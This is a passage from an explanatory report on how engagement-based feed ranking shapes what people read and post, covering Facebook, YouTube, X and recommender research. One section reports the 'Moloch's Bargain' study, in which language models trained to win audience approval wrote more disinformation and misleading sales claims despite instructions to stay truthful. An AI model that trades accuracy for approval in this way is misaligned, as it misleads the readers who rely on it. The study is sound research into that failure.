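In the model, a higher η increases engagement but also increases misinformation (the average distance between the truth and the articles people read) and polarisation (the distance between what the two sides read). In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 on the model's scale and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. Personalising the ranking, so that each side's clicks count mainly for its own feed, raised engagement and polarisation further but had little effect on misinformation.

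The result depends on extreme readers being the most active. If everyone is equally likely to highlight an article they agree with, moderate articles get the most highlights, because most readers are moderate. A higher η then reduces misinformation and polarisation, while engagement still rises. Germano and colleagues cite data on over 10 million US Facebook users to argue that both cases occur. Shares of political news were concentrated at the two extremes, but shares of sport and entertainment were not.

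In this model, ranking by clicks alone does no harm. This follows from the assumption that readers can't see how extreme an article is until they open it, so all articles on the same side look equally attractive. The result therefore doesn't apply to clickbait, which wins clicks because its headline looks more attractive than others.

Germano and colleagues also looked for the effect in surveys from Italy and the United States. In 2018, Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" update gave more weight to shares and reactions, which corresponds to raising η. Afterwards, people who got their political information online, particularly from Facebook, became more likely to report extreme views than people who didn't. They also became more hostile to the other side. This fits the model, but people chose for themselves where to get their news, and the update also increased personalisation. Italy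 held a general election that March too, which may have affected the two groups differently. Randomised experiments on Facebook in 2020 changed what people saw without a measurable effect on their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that the experiments, which lasted three months, were too short, and that changing the feeds of a small fraction of users can't reproduce what happens when everyone's feed changes.

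### Testing the loop on people

D'Ignazi and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, tested a similar model on volunteers. Results from their random lists had already confirmed the model's assumptions about behaviour. People clicked more on articles that matched their politics, and people with extreme views were the most active. About half of this group said they would like or share the article after reading it, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and centrists.

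The main experiment had 1,534 participants, and each person's reactions changed the list that the next person saw. Everyone chose one of ten articles about the same event, read it, and said whether they would like it, share it, both or neither. The topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Some lists used only clicks and were not personalised. Others were personalised by political side and added a reward of 100 for a like or share to the reward of 1 for a click.

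With the personalised lists that included the reward, extreme articles got about 20% more clicks from people on the same side as the article, mostly at the expense of centrist articles. For right-leaning readers, the average extreme-right article rose from about eighth place to third. Centrists' choices didn't change significantly. People chose more extreme articles on every topic, although the increase for climate change could have been due to chance. The gap between what left-leaning and right-leaning people read widened on every topic except gender policies.

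There were only three lists for each combination of topic and ranking. Clicks on the same list influence one another, so they aren't independent, and three lists are too few for a significance test that treats each list as one observation. The results still held when the researchers grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Only simulations varied them separately, and there both made reading more extreme and more polarised, with personalisation generally having the larger effect. The experiment's reward was also very large. By comparison, X's August 2026 weights count a predicted repost 2.5 times as much as a predicted click, and even copying a link only 50 times as much. The simulations suggest that smaller rewards have smaller effects in the same direction.

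### What lasted after a boost ended

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies the loop on a real platform. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps ran a campaign against late-night viewing, in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the recommender added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until each user had received one of the videos. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who got no bonus.

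The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. That week, the group with the bonus used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.2% more overall, though only 18% of them received a reminder video, compared with 2% of the other group. After the bonus ended, their total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Their late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

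Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated many people's interest in celebrities. It rarely showed these people celebrity videos, so it had little data to correct the estimate. When the bonus led it to show them one, they watched it, and the recommender learned from their reaction. If so, this is the problem of unseen posts in a live system, and the bonus served as accidental exploration.

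The contents of the feeds support this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommended videos about games was 3.9% larger than in the other group, the share about anime was 2.5% larger, and the share about books was 2.4% smaller. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already got before the campaign. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change. Luo and colleagues report that celebrity recommendations rose most for people who had previously received a moderate number, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

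Other explanations remain possible. The reminders may have worked as advertising for the app, which Luo and colleagues consider unlikely but can't rule out. People may also have got into the habit of staying up. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so more night-time viewing could change the mix of videos even if the recommender had learned nothing new about anyone. The platform could have separated these explanations by showing the videos to another group and keeping that group's reactions out of the training data.

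The experiment also didn't measure whether people were glad they had watched more. The recommender may have corrected a mistake about their tastes, or it may have found videos that were harder to stop watching. Either would increase use of the app, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

### When the loop reduces extreme content

Researchers who used bots to follow YouTube's recommendations found that the recommendations led to increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. Studies of real people's browsing found that viewers mostly reached such videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation that reproduces both findings.

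The simulation has 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right videos appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. In each round, the recommender offers a user 20 videos based on what the ten users with the most similar histories have watched, and the user picks one.

When the simulated users picked videos at random, as a bot might, the recommender showed them a growing share of extreme videos. For users who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 rounds. When users were more likely to pick videos they valued more, they watched no more extreme content than if they had chosen the same way from the whole catalogue, and on average they watched less of it. Most users passed over the niche videos, so the recommender was less likely to keep offering them.

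Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried only one set of parameters and compare their result to an existence proof. The result shows that a simple recommender can behave this way, but not that YouTube's does.

The simulation and Germano and colleagues' model produce opposite results largely because they give extreme users different amounts of influence. In the simulation, every user picks one video per round and there are no likes or shares, so extreme users generate no more data than anyone else. This resembles the version of Germano and colleagues' model in which everyone is equally likely to highlight an article, and extreme content declines in that version too.

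For clickbait, the more important assumption is that the simulated users choose videos in proportion to their value. Clickbait by definition gets more clicks than its value merits. If clicks had followed value in the earlier example, with a click rate of 4% for clickbait and 6% for informative posts, the same ten rounds would have cut clickbait from 10% of the feed to 0.2%. Clickbait can also attract a broad audience, while the extreme videos in the simulation appeal to only a few people. The simulation is therefore a good reason to doubt that a loop must push ordinary viewers towards fringe politics, but it provides little evidence about headlines that many people click on and regret.

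Neither model lets people's tastes change. If people come to prefer what they are shown, the loop could have a stronger effect than either predicts. In a 2023 review, Stray and colleagues found some evidence for every link between what people see, think and engage with. The effects were often small or depended on the setting, and no study they knew of had measured the whole cycle on a real recommender. They suggested that averages might hide large effects on a few people, or slow effects that build up as people repeatedly see the same themes.

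## How do people who post respond to the ranking?

The ranking changes what people post, which strengthens the feedback loop. People can see how many likes, reposts and views their posts get, and many of them adjust. If provocations reach more people than explainers, some people will write more provocations and others will stop writing explainers. The recommender then has more provocations to choose from.

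If people post more rage bait because engagement ranking rewards it, their followers see more of it even in a chronological feed. Audits that compare a ranked feed with a chronological one don't measure this change, because both feeds draw on the same posts. Suppose rage bait made up 5% of posts before a platform introduced engagement ranking and 10% after people adapted to it, and that the ranked feed is now 15% rage bait. The audit would measure an amplification of 1.5, but readers of the ranked feed see three times as much rage bait as they did before the ranking was introduced.

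### What studies of beliefs leave out

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in a Harvard journal, Clementson (2026) argues that debates about feeds focus on whether they change readers' beliefs and so overlook how feeds affect what people post. Clementson describes ranking by engagement as a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, so people learn what spreads and the information available to everyone gradually changes.

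Several large studies have found little effect on beliefs. During the 2020 US election, Meta and academic researchers cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users. After three months, the change had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026). Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans and found no significant link between using any of four platforms and getting worse at telling true claims from false ones. However, Clementson cites an experiment on X in which the ranked feed shifted some political opinions.

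Experiments like Meta's can't detect changes in what people post, because the ranking stays the same outside the experiment and people who post have no reason to write differently. Ranking could therefore have a large effect on what people post even if these experiments find no effect on beliefs, though such a finding isn't evidence that it does. There is reasonable evidence that people post more of what earns them reactions, but how far ranking has changed the overall mix of posts is much less clear.

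### Likes can teach people to express outrage

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The others, who were less politically engaged on average, had tweeted about a passenger forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. A classifier trained on 26,000 labelled tweets identified tweets expressing moral outrage, defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, combined with blame or a wish to punish.

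When the likes and shares for someone's outraged tweets doubled, they expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. This estimate adjusts for how much the person tweeted, their number of followers, the reactions to their other tweets, and their outrage over the past week. The effect was small, but larger for people with a shorter history on Twitter, as you would expect if long-standing users had already learned what their followers reward. The effect was weaker or absent for negative tweets in general.

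People whose networks were more politically extreme also expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and their outrage depended less on likes. Brady and colleagues suggest that these people could learn what was normal by watching others. But outraged people may also choose to follow more extreme accounts, and the tweet data can't separate the two explanations.

Two experiments with 120 participants each tested cause and effect more directly. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary new network, then spent 30 rounds choosing whether to post an outraged or a neutral political tweet, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as the rounds went on. The tweets they had scrolled through affected their choices already in the first round. Participants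 who had seen 75% outraged tweets favoured the outraged tweet by about five to one, while those who had seen only neutral tweets favoured the neutral one by 1.7 to one.

In the second experiment, tweets got more likes when they matched the network's normal style, and participants learned to post neutral tweets as well as outraged ones. A feed that brought more likes to calm posts might therefore encourage people to post more calmly.

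The experiments show that people can learn from likes, but they don't show how hard people try to earn likes when nobody has set that as the goal. Participants also chose between ready-made tweets rather than writing their own. Neither the experiments nor the analysis of Twitter data tested the effect of changing the ranking. Brady and colleagues reason that a recommender can influence what people express because it affects how many people see each post, and therefore how many likes it gets. A platform could test this by changing how it ranks posts from randomly chosen communities and tracking what their members post over the following months.

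### A game between creators

People who post can change more than their tone. They can also put more work into a post, for instance by checking facts. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model how creators divide their effort between quality (Q) and tricks (G), such as sensational wording. In one version of the model:

engagement = Q + G

cost to the creator = Q + γG

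value to the reader = Q − G/t + α

Here γ (gamma) is the effort that tricks take relative to quality. It is less than 1, so tricks are the easier way to gain engagement. The reader's tolerance for tricks is t, and α (alpha) is how much a post made with no effort is worth to the reader, compared with doing something else.

Each creator makes one post. For each reader, the platform leaves out posts whose value to that reader is below zero, since the reader would not stay for them, and shows the remaining post with the highest engagement. The creator of the chosen post earns 1, but every creator's costs are subtracted, whether or not their post is chosen. Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing only their own strategy.

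If a post still has some value to spare, its creator can add tricks and the reader will stay. Creators who are competing hard therefore keep adding them until the value reaches zero, which happens when:

G = t(Q + α)

A creator who adds more tricks must also add quality to keep the reader. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, and even well-researched posts get sensational headlines. The proof requires that all readers have the same tolerance for tricks and that tricks take effort. If tolerance varies, quality and tricks rise together among posts aimed at the same readers, but not necessarily across the whole platform.

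A creator who knew exactly how much effort a rival would put in could win by putting in slightly more, so at equilibrium creators vary their effort at random. The table shows the model's average results for two creators and identical readers, using the invented values t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1.

| What the platform ranks by | Quality of the post shown | Tricks | Engagement | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
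| Engagement | 0.52 | 1.51 | 2.03 | 0.003 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under random choice, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances of being shown, so creators make none. Readers are still much better off than under engagement ranking, where the tricks cancel out almost all of the posts' value. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random choice is better for identical readers whenever α is above zero. If α is zero or less, readers gain nothing under either method, so the advantage of random choice depends on effortless posts being worth seeing. That is plausible for friends' holiday photos but less so for news.

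In a version of the model about viewing time, with two groups of readers, Immorlica and colleagues found that engagement ranking could be better or worse for readers than random choice. It did better when the groups had fairly similar tolerance for tricks.

In the table, a company that earns money from engagement would have no reason to rank by quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this is always true if readers are identical, but the opposite can be true if some readers tolerate more tricks than others. A post with enough tricks to win over tolerant readers drives others away, so each creator aims at one group. With many groups, each creator can expect to win only a small share of readers and so puts in little effort. Ranking by quality avoids this split and can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. The proof covers two creators, tricks that take no effort, and a large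 number of carefully spaced levels of tolerance, though numerical estimates suggest that two levels are enough.

Making tricks harder can lower quality. If γ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example, average quality under engagement ranking falls from 0.52 to 0.14, because creators still need tricks to win and the tricks use up more of their effort. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because creators would then spend less effort working out how to game them. But the same increase in γ raises the value to the reader from 0.003 to 0.08, because more creators stop short of the maximum level of tricks. By this reasoning, X's publishing its weights could lead to better-made posts without making readers any better off.

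The model also assumes that readers can judge a post before they consume it, so nobody is fooled, which fits clickbait poorly. When Immorlica and colleagues apply the model to clicks, they treat zero value as the point where a reader quits the platform. Ranking by quality is also an ideal, because a platform can't observe quality directly. The researchers suggest approximating it by asking some readers for feedback.

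Immorlica and colleagues checked whether quality and tricks rise together in practice, using a survey in which 1,730 people answered questions about tweets from their ranked and chronological feeds. They measured tricks by how angry the tweet's author seemed, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of favourites. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in rank order, the correlation was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed it was 0.004, which could easily be chance.

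This only weakly supports the theory. Favourites are a form of engagement, so the correlation may only mean that angry tweets get more of them. A better test would measure quality by something other than readers' reactions, such as the tweets' accuracy.

### Getting paid for attention on X

On X, popular posts can also earn money. From July 2023 until 7 September 2026, the Creator Revenue Sharing programme paid people according to how often their posts appeared on screens. *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters...* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles Robby Lefkowitz, who posts provocative stories about dating as "Murray Hill Guy". One post, a screenshot about a cancelled date, drew more than 50 million views. Lefkowitz has typically earned between $3,000 and $10,000 a month and welcomes even a wave of hostile quote-posts, telling *Fortune* that "Any engagement is good". Lefkowitz also admitted that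 one story about a real woman was made up.

Lefkowitz and other paid creators said the programme had helped change what appeared on X, though it hadn't created the urge to post. This fits the theory, but a few people's accounts can't show how much the payments changed. Many would have posted provocations for the attention alone.

X tried several times to fix its revenue-sharing programme. According to a Ukrainian report, *X замінює стару програму розподілу доходів на винагороди за оригінальний контент* (Sizov, 2026), X cut payments in April 2026 to clickbait accounts and to aggregators, which mostly repost other people's material. Musk had reversed another change, which gave more weight to views from a creator's own region, after popular accounts complained.

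In July, X began using an improved Grok-based detector to find accounts that ask for reactions, for instance by promising to follow everyone who replies. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that anyone who did this three or more times would lose their payments and could be suspended. X also said it had found 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment cycle. When someone reposted a video with a new introduction or watermark, the original uploader would now get credit for its paid views.

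The July rule targets people who ask for reactions, but people can post rage bait that draws replies without asking for them. X may not punish even those who ask openly. Lefkowitz often posted recordings of women's dating profiles or TikTok videos and asked followers to comment on the women's looks, but told Roytburg that X had never been in touch about breaking its rules.

X eventually decided that the programme's incentives had become misaligned and replaced it with Original Content Rewards. To qualify, an account needs 500 verified followers and 500,000 home-feed views from verified users over 90 days. Ammon News' *X replaces ‘misaligned’ revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards* (2026) lists original reporting, analysis, photos and memes among the posts that count. Copied posts, requests for engagement and "potentially harmful" content don't count.

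The new programme should discourage copying, but people who write their own rage bait can still qualify. X approved Lefkowitz on the first day. Payments now depend on how many paying subscribers see a post in their home feed, and the recommender still selects posts for that feed largely by predicting subscribers' reactions. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X launches new bonus program for video creators* that X added another scheme in November, which offers cash to invited users who post videos.

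### Language models trained to win an audience

A person may need months to learn what an audience rewards, but a language model can learn it from thousands of reactions in a single round of training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects truthfulness. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write social media posts about real news articles, as well as sales pitches and campaign statements.

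For each article, a model wrote two posts, and 20 simulated readers chose the one they preferred. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all the readers, using different short biographies. El and Zou then trained the writing model to produce more posts like the winners. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments on each post. El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles and used GPT-4o to check the posts for disinformation.

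| Model | Training | Share of posts with disinformation | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 1.7% | – |
| Qwen | Winning posts only | 4.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen | Winning posts and comments | 4.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama | None | 7.8% | – |
| Llama | Winning posts only | 6.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama | Winning posts and comments | 5.5% | 52.4% |

The paper's summary highlights a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. One of its posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the article said at least 78. El and Zou had told the models to remain truthful. Llama, however, became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require falsehoods. But for both models, disinformation rose by 22% to 27% in the campaign statements, and misleading claims rose by 6% to 57% in sales pitches.

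The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they replaced the biographies with details such as age, education and income, the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation under text feedback shrank to 77%, and training on winning posts alone no longer increased it. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average. Misleading sales claims and populist language in campaign statements still increased.

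El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This suggests that simulated readers can predict which pitches people like. It doesn't show that false claims made the pitches more appealing, or that the same would happen with news posts. El and Zou acknowledge that real readers may know something about the subject and react badly to invented details. Their simulated readers saw only the competing posts, without an article to check them against.

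## Do better behavioural signals solve the problem?

Platforms found out long ago that ranking by clicks rewards bait. They usually responded by ranking posts on some other behaviour that is harder to get with a misleading headline. Each new signal removed some of the bait, but then posters learned how to prompt the new behaviour, or a different kind of bait turned out to be good at prompting it.

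### From views to viewing time

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team was training its system to maximise clicks. Views rose sharply, but Business Insider reports that people often moved from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. From March 2012, viewing time was the main signal for recommendations, although clicks still counted.

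An oversold thumbnail gets a click but only a few seconds of viewing, so it lost much of its value when YouTube began ranking videos by viewing time. YouTube reported that total viewing time rose immediately, and took this as a sign that people were happier with what they found. The increase doesn't show that, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, visits also get longer when videos become harder to stop watching.

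Creators adapted within months. Some made their videos shorter so that more viewers would reach the end, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this could backfire, because it was rewarding videos that lengthened a person's whole session on the site. But rewarding session length still favours creators who can keep people watching for twenty minutes to see two minutes of material.

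By 2019 YouTube was looking for other measures. Fortune (2019) reported that executives had begun talking about rewarding videos for responsibility, but the company wouldn't discuss its new metrics or say whether it had abandoned watch time.

### What people do after a click

Facebook kept using clicks but added two other signals, which El-Arini and Tang (2014) describe in *News Feed FYI*. The first was whether people who clicked a link stayed away to read or came straight back to Facebook. The second was how many people liked, commented on or shared a post compared with how many clicked on it. Facebook had also asked people which headlines they preferred, and 80% of the time they chose ones that helped them decide, before clicking, whether to read the article.

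Reading time and comments per click can both make a good article look bad. Digiday objected that using reading time might punish publishers that deliver news efficiently, since a reader who only wants last night's score needs five seconds. Comments per click favours articles that people argue about. If 1,000 people click on an article about new bus times and five comment, while 1,000 click on an article insulting cyclists and 80 comment, the insulting article is rated as more valuable.

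Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) that the update had helped, but that Pages (the public profiles of publishers and businesses) still relied on clickbait and people still complained about it.

### How a clickbait classifier works

Facebook then examined the headlines themselves. Its staff judged whether each headline withheld information that people needed to understand what the article was about, and whether it exaggerated the article in a misleading way. They categorised tens of thousands of headlines and checked each other's work. Software then looked for phrases that were common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as a spam filter does.

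Facebook didn't publish the arithmetic, but a simple spam filter works like this. Suppose one headline in ten is clickbait, and "you'll never believe" appears in 2% of clickbait headlines and 0.02% of other headlines. The phrase is 100 times as common in clickbait, so finding it in a headline raises the odds of clickbait from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of about 92%.

The 2016 system demoted links from Pages and websites that consistently posted clickbait. *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) describes an improved version that used hundreds of thousands of headlines and could demote individual posts. It also detected withheld information and exaggeration separately, which had proved more accurate. Clickbait phrases differ between languages, and Facebook extended the demotions to ten more during 2018.

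A company paper from 2025 gives a more exact account of a demotion. In *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System*, Blahut, Koupil and colleagues describe tests at Seznam.cz, a Czech internet company whose feed mixes news, videos and podcasts. A language model trained on labelled titles gives each new title a clickbait score c between 0 and 1. The simplest of their methods multiplies the item's ranking score by a factor that falls as c rises. With the settings they used, the factor is:

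f(c) = 0.4 + 0.6 / (1 + 0.031^(1.5 − 5c))

A title with a c of 0.1 keeps 98% of its score, one with 0.3 keeps 70%, and one with 0.5 keeps 42%. Every title keeps at least 40%. An item with a c of 0.5 can still outrank a rival with a plain title if its original score was about 2.4 times as high.

Blahut and colleagues compared this with three ways of changing the model itself. The first feeds the clickbait score into a side branch during training and sets it to zero when ranking, so that the main model learns what people would click on without the bait. The second penalises the model for predicting many clicks on clickbait. The third uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out recommendations and is rewarded for avoiding clickbait. The table shows the results of A/B tests on live users. "Immediate exits" is the share of clicks after which the person left the article at once.

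| Method | Heavy clickbait displayed | Clicks | Time spent on items | Immediate exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the score | −77.9% | −2.9% | −1.5% | −3.3% |
| Side branch | −12.1% | −0.6% | +0.8% | −0.3% |
| Penalty in training | −81.4% | −14.7% | +2.2% | −13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | −43.5% | −14.6% | −3.2% | −6.1% |

Blahut and colleagues preferred the multiplier because it removed most of the heavy clickbait while losing few clicks. A company that cared less about clicks might choose the training penalty, since with it people spent more time on what they opened and abandoned less of it. The researchers didn't ask readers which feed they liked better.

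Seznam already ranked articles by a combination of predicted clicks and predicted time spent, but still displayed plenty of clickbait. Blahut and colleagues found that people quickly leave some clickbait articles but stay interested in others, so viewing time can't identify the second kind. Some of those may be good articles with teasing titles, and demoting them wouldn't help readers.

A classifier also detects only the faults that someone has defined and labelled. Facebook's two criteria concern the gap between a headline and its article. A post that openly insults half its readers meets neither, because it withholds nothing and has no article to exaggerate. To catch it, staff would have to notice the problem, define it and label examples, and by then people may have moved on to something else. Facebook did extend its list. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*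 (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) catalogues internal documents that include a plan to stop counting engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments towards one of the company's main metrics.

Even correctly labelling a post as bad may not change what people see. According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a *Washington Post* investigation, Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems judged to be bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top.

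### Facebook's points for conversation

The metric was "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which Facebook introduced in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg said the feed would favour posts from friends, family and groups over those from businesses and media. He complained that reading news or watching video was too often "just a passive experience" (Nieman Lab, 2018). He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

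Documents that former product manager Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 revealed a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, *The Wall Street Journal*).

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how staff, given little more than a month, decided how much each reaction should count. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback was meaningful to give and receive. They also ran experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to estimate how many more posts people would write in response. In the resulting scale, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment was worth 30. A comment could be significant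 if it had at least five different words. The company could multiply the points by 0.5 if the poster and the person responding were only members of the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

Neither method involved asking readers whether the posts that drew these reactions were worth seeing. If a friend's like counted in full, at 1 point, a five-word insult from a stranger counted for 9 points (30 × 0.3).

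The change did some of what Facebook wanted. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. People found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped.

Jonah Peretti, then head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best. One, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same pattern with other popular publishers.

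Political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The previous section's experiments would lead you to expect this response. But this is the parties' own account, and blaming Facebook was a convenient excuse for negative campaigning.

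The best evidence that changing the weights on behavioural signals can help comes from Facebook's "angry" reaction. Like the other emoji reactions, it originally counted as much as five likes. In 2019, company data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight to 1.5 and then, in late 2020, to zero. According to Nieman Lab, Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were as active as before.

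Other fixes did involve tradeoffs. Facebook's ranking boosted posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains. In spring 2020 the company reduced that boost for political and health posts, after finding in tests that this limited false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", to measure whether the feed was good for people, but under this condition a change that limited false content could be rejected for materially lowering MSI.

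### Facebook's defence

A Facebook spokesperson responded that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that contact with friends and family on the platform was better for people's well-being than the alternative (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). The company also told Metz that it had tested several versions of MSI before the launch and had kept refining it. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotes. He argued that some proposed fixes do more harm than good, so a company can take research seriously without acting on every idea.

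Clegg's point about selection is reasonable. Haugen's documents are a partial record, and many express the opinions of individual employees. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* gives a former employee's view that outsiders easily misread the documents because they don't know the company's internal "posting culture".

The argument about polarisation is also sound as far as it goes, but MSI could have promoted rage bait without being a main cause of America's divisions. Facebook partly conceded the rage bait charge in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff. It wrote that everyone has a "rogue uncle" or old classmate with extreme views, and that the 2018 change made people more likely to see their posts.

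### Recent changes

Platforms were still adding to their lists of faults in 2025. In *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (2025), Meta admitted that the feed didn't consistently offer posts people enjoyed, and promised to cut the reach and earnings of accounts that manipulate the ranking. Engadget's *Meta finally acknowledges that Facebook has a major spam problem* reports that the targets included long, distracting captions, captions unrelated to the post, and networks that coordinate fake engagement.

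A more ambitious approach is to choose candidate posts by their meaning. In March 2026 LinkedIn replaced five systems for finding candidates with one language model, which matches posts to members much as X's search does. ByteByteGo's *How to Fight Clickbait*, a review of engineering papers by LinkedIn, Meta and Google, argues that this gives bait less of an advantage, because a post asking people to comment "DONE" has little meaning to match.

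The advantage is probably modest. LinkedIn's model still uses the posts a member recently engaged with and how popular each post is, and a second model still ranks what it finds. YouTube's equivalent, PLUM, also learns from users' activity, and one of its main results was a 4.96% rise in click-through rate on YouTube Shorts. Matching by meaning is good at finding the right subject, but a misleading headline about gardening will reach gardeners just as an honest one does.

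Meta has also given people more control over the topics they see. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool for choosing topics, and *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook users can now add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot. Unlike clicks, these choices are stated preferences, but someone who asks for more politics hasn't said whether they want analysis or insults.

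### How much weight should each signal get?

Companies usually set weights by A/B tests, surveys and judgement. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, offer a theory of how to do it. They judge each kind of behaviour by three properties:

- Value-faithfulness (VF) is how much more of the behaviour a better post is expected to get than a worse one. "Better" means that the reader would value it more on reflection.
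- Noise is how much the prediction would vary if engineers trained the model on a different sample of data. Its measure is the variance, σ². Rare reactions tend to be noisier.
- Strategy-robustness (A) is how costly it is for someone to produce more of the behaviour without making the post any better.

In their model, two people compete for the first place in one reader's feed. Milli and colleagues prove that the better post is most likely to win when each weight is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by variance:

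w ∝ VF / σ²

Suppose a recommender uses clicks and saves (bookmarking a post to read later). The better post leads by 1 unit on clicks and by 3 on saves, but predictions of saves are noisier, with a variance of 9 compared with 1 for clicks. The formula gives clicks a weight of 1/1 = 1 and saves a weight of 3/9 = 1/3, so clicks get three times the weight of saves. The table shows how often the better post would come first.

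| Weight on clicks : saves | Better post comes first |
|---|---|
| 1 : 0 (clicks only) | 76% |
| 0 : 1 (saves only) | 76% |
| 1 : 3 (by faithfulness alone) | 78% |
| 3 : 1 (faithfulness and noise) | 84% |

Although saves are three times as faithful as clicks, they should get only a third of the weight because they are noisier. So even a company that cares only about its readers can have a good reason to rely on clicks. It also has a reason to collect more data on saves. If the variance of saves fell to 1, they should get three times the weight of clicks, and the better post would come first 99% of the time.

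Gaming makes no difference to the reader in this model. Each person puts effort into faking a behaviour in proportion to its weight divided by how hard it is to fake, w/A. If saves are five times as hard to fake as clicks, and clicks have three times the weight, both people put 15 times as much effort into faking clicks as saves. Since faking is equally hard for both people, they make the same effort, and the fakery cancels out and only wastes their time. I don't find this very reassuring, because a site that doesn't mind misleading people can fake clicks more easily than a careful newspaper can, and then the effort no longer cancels out. The model also keeps each post's value fixed, whereas in Immorlica and colleagues' model tricks make posts worse for the reader.

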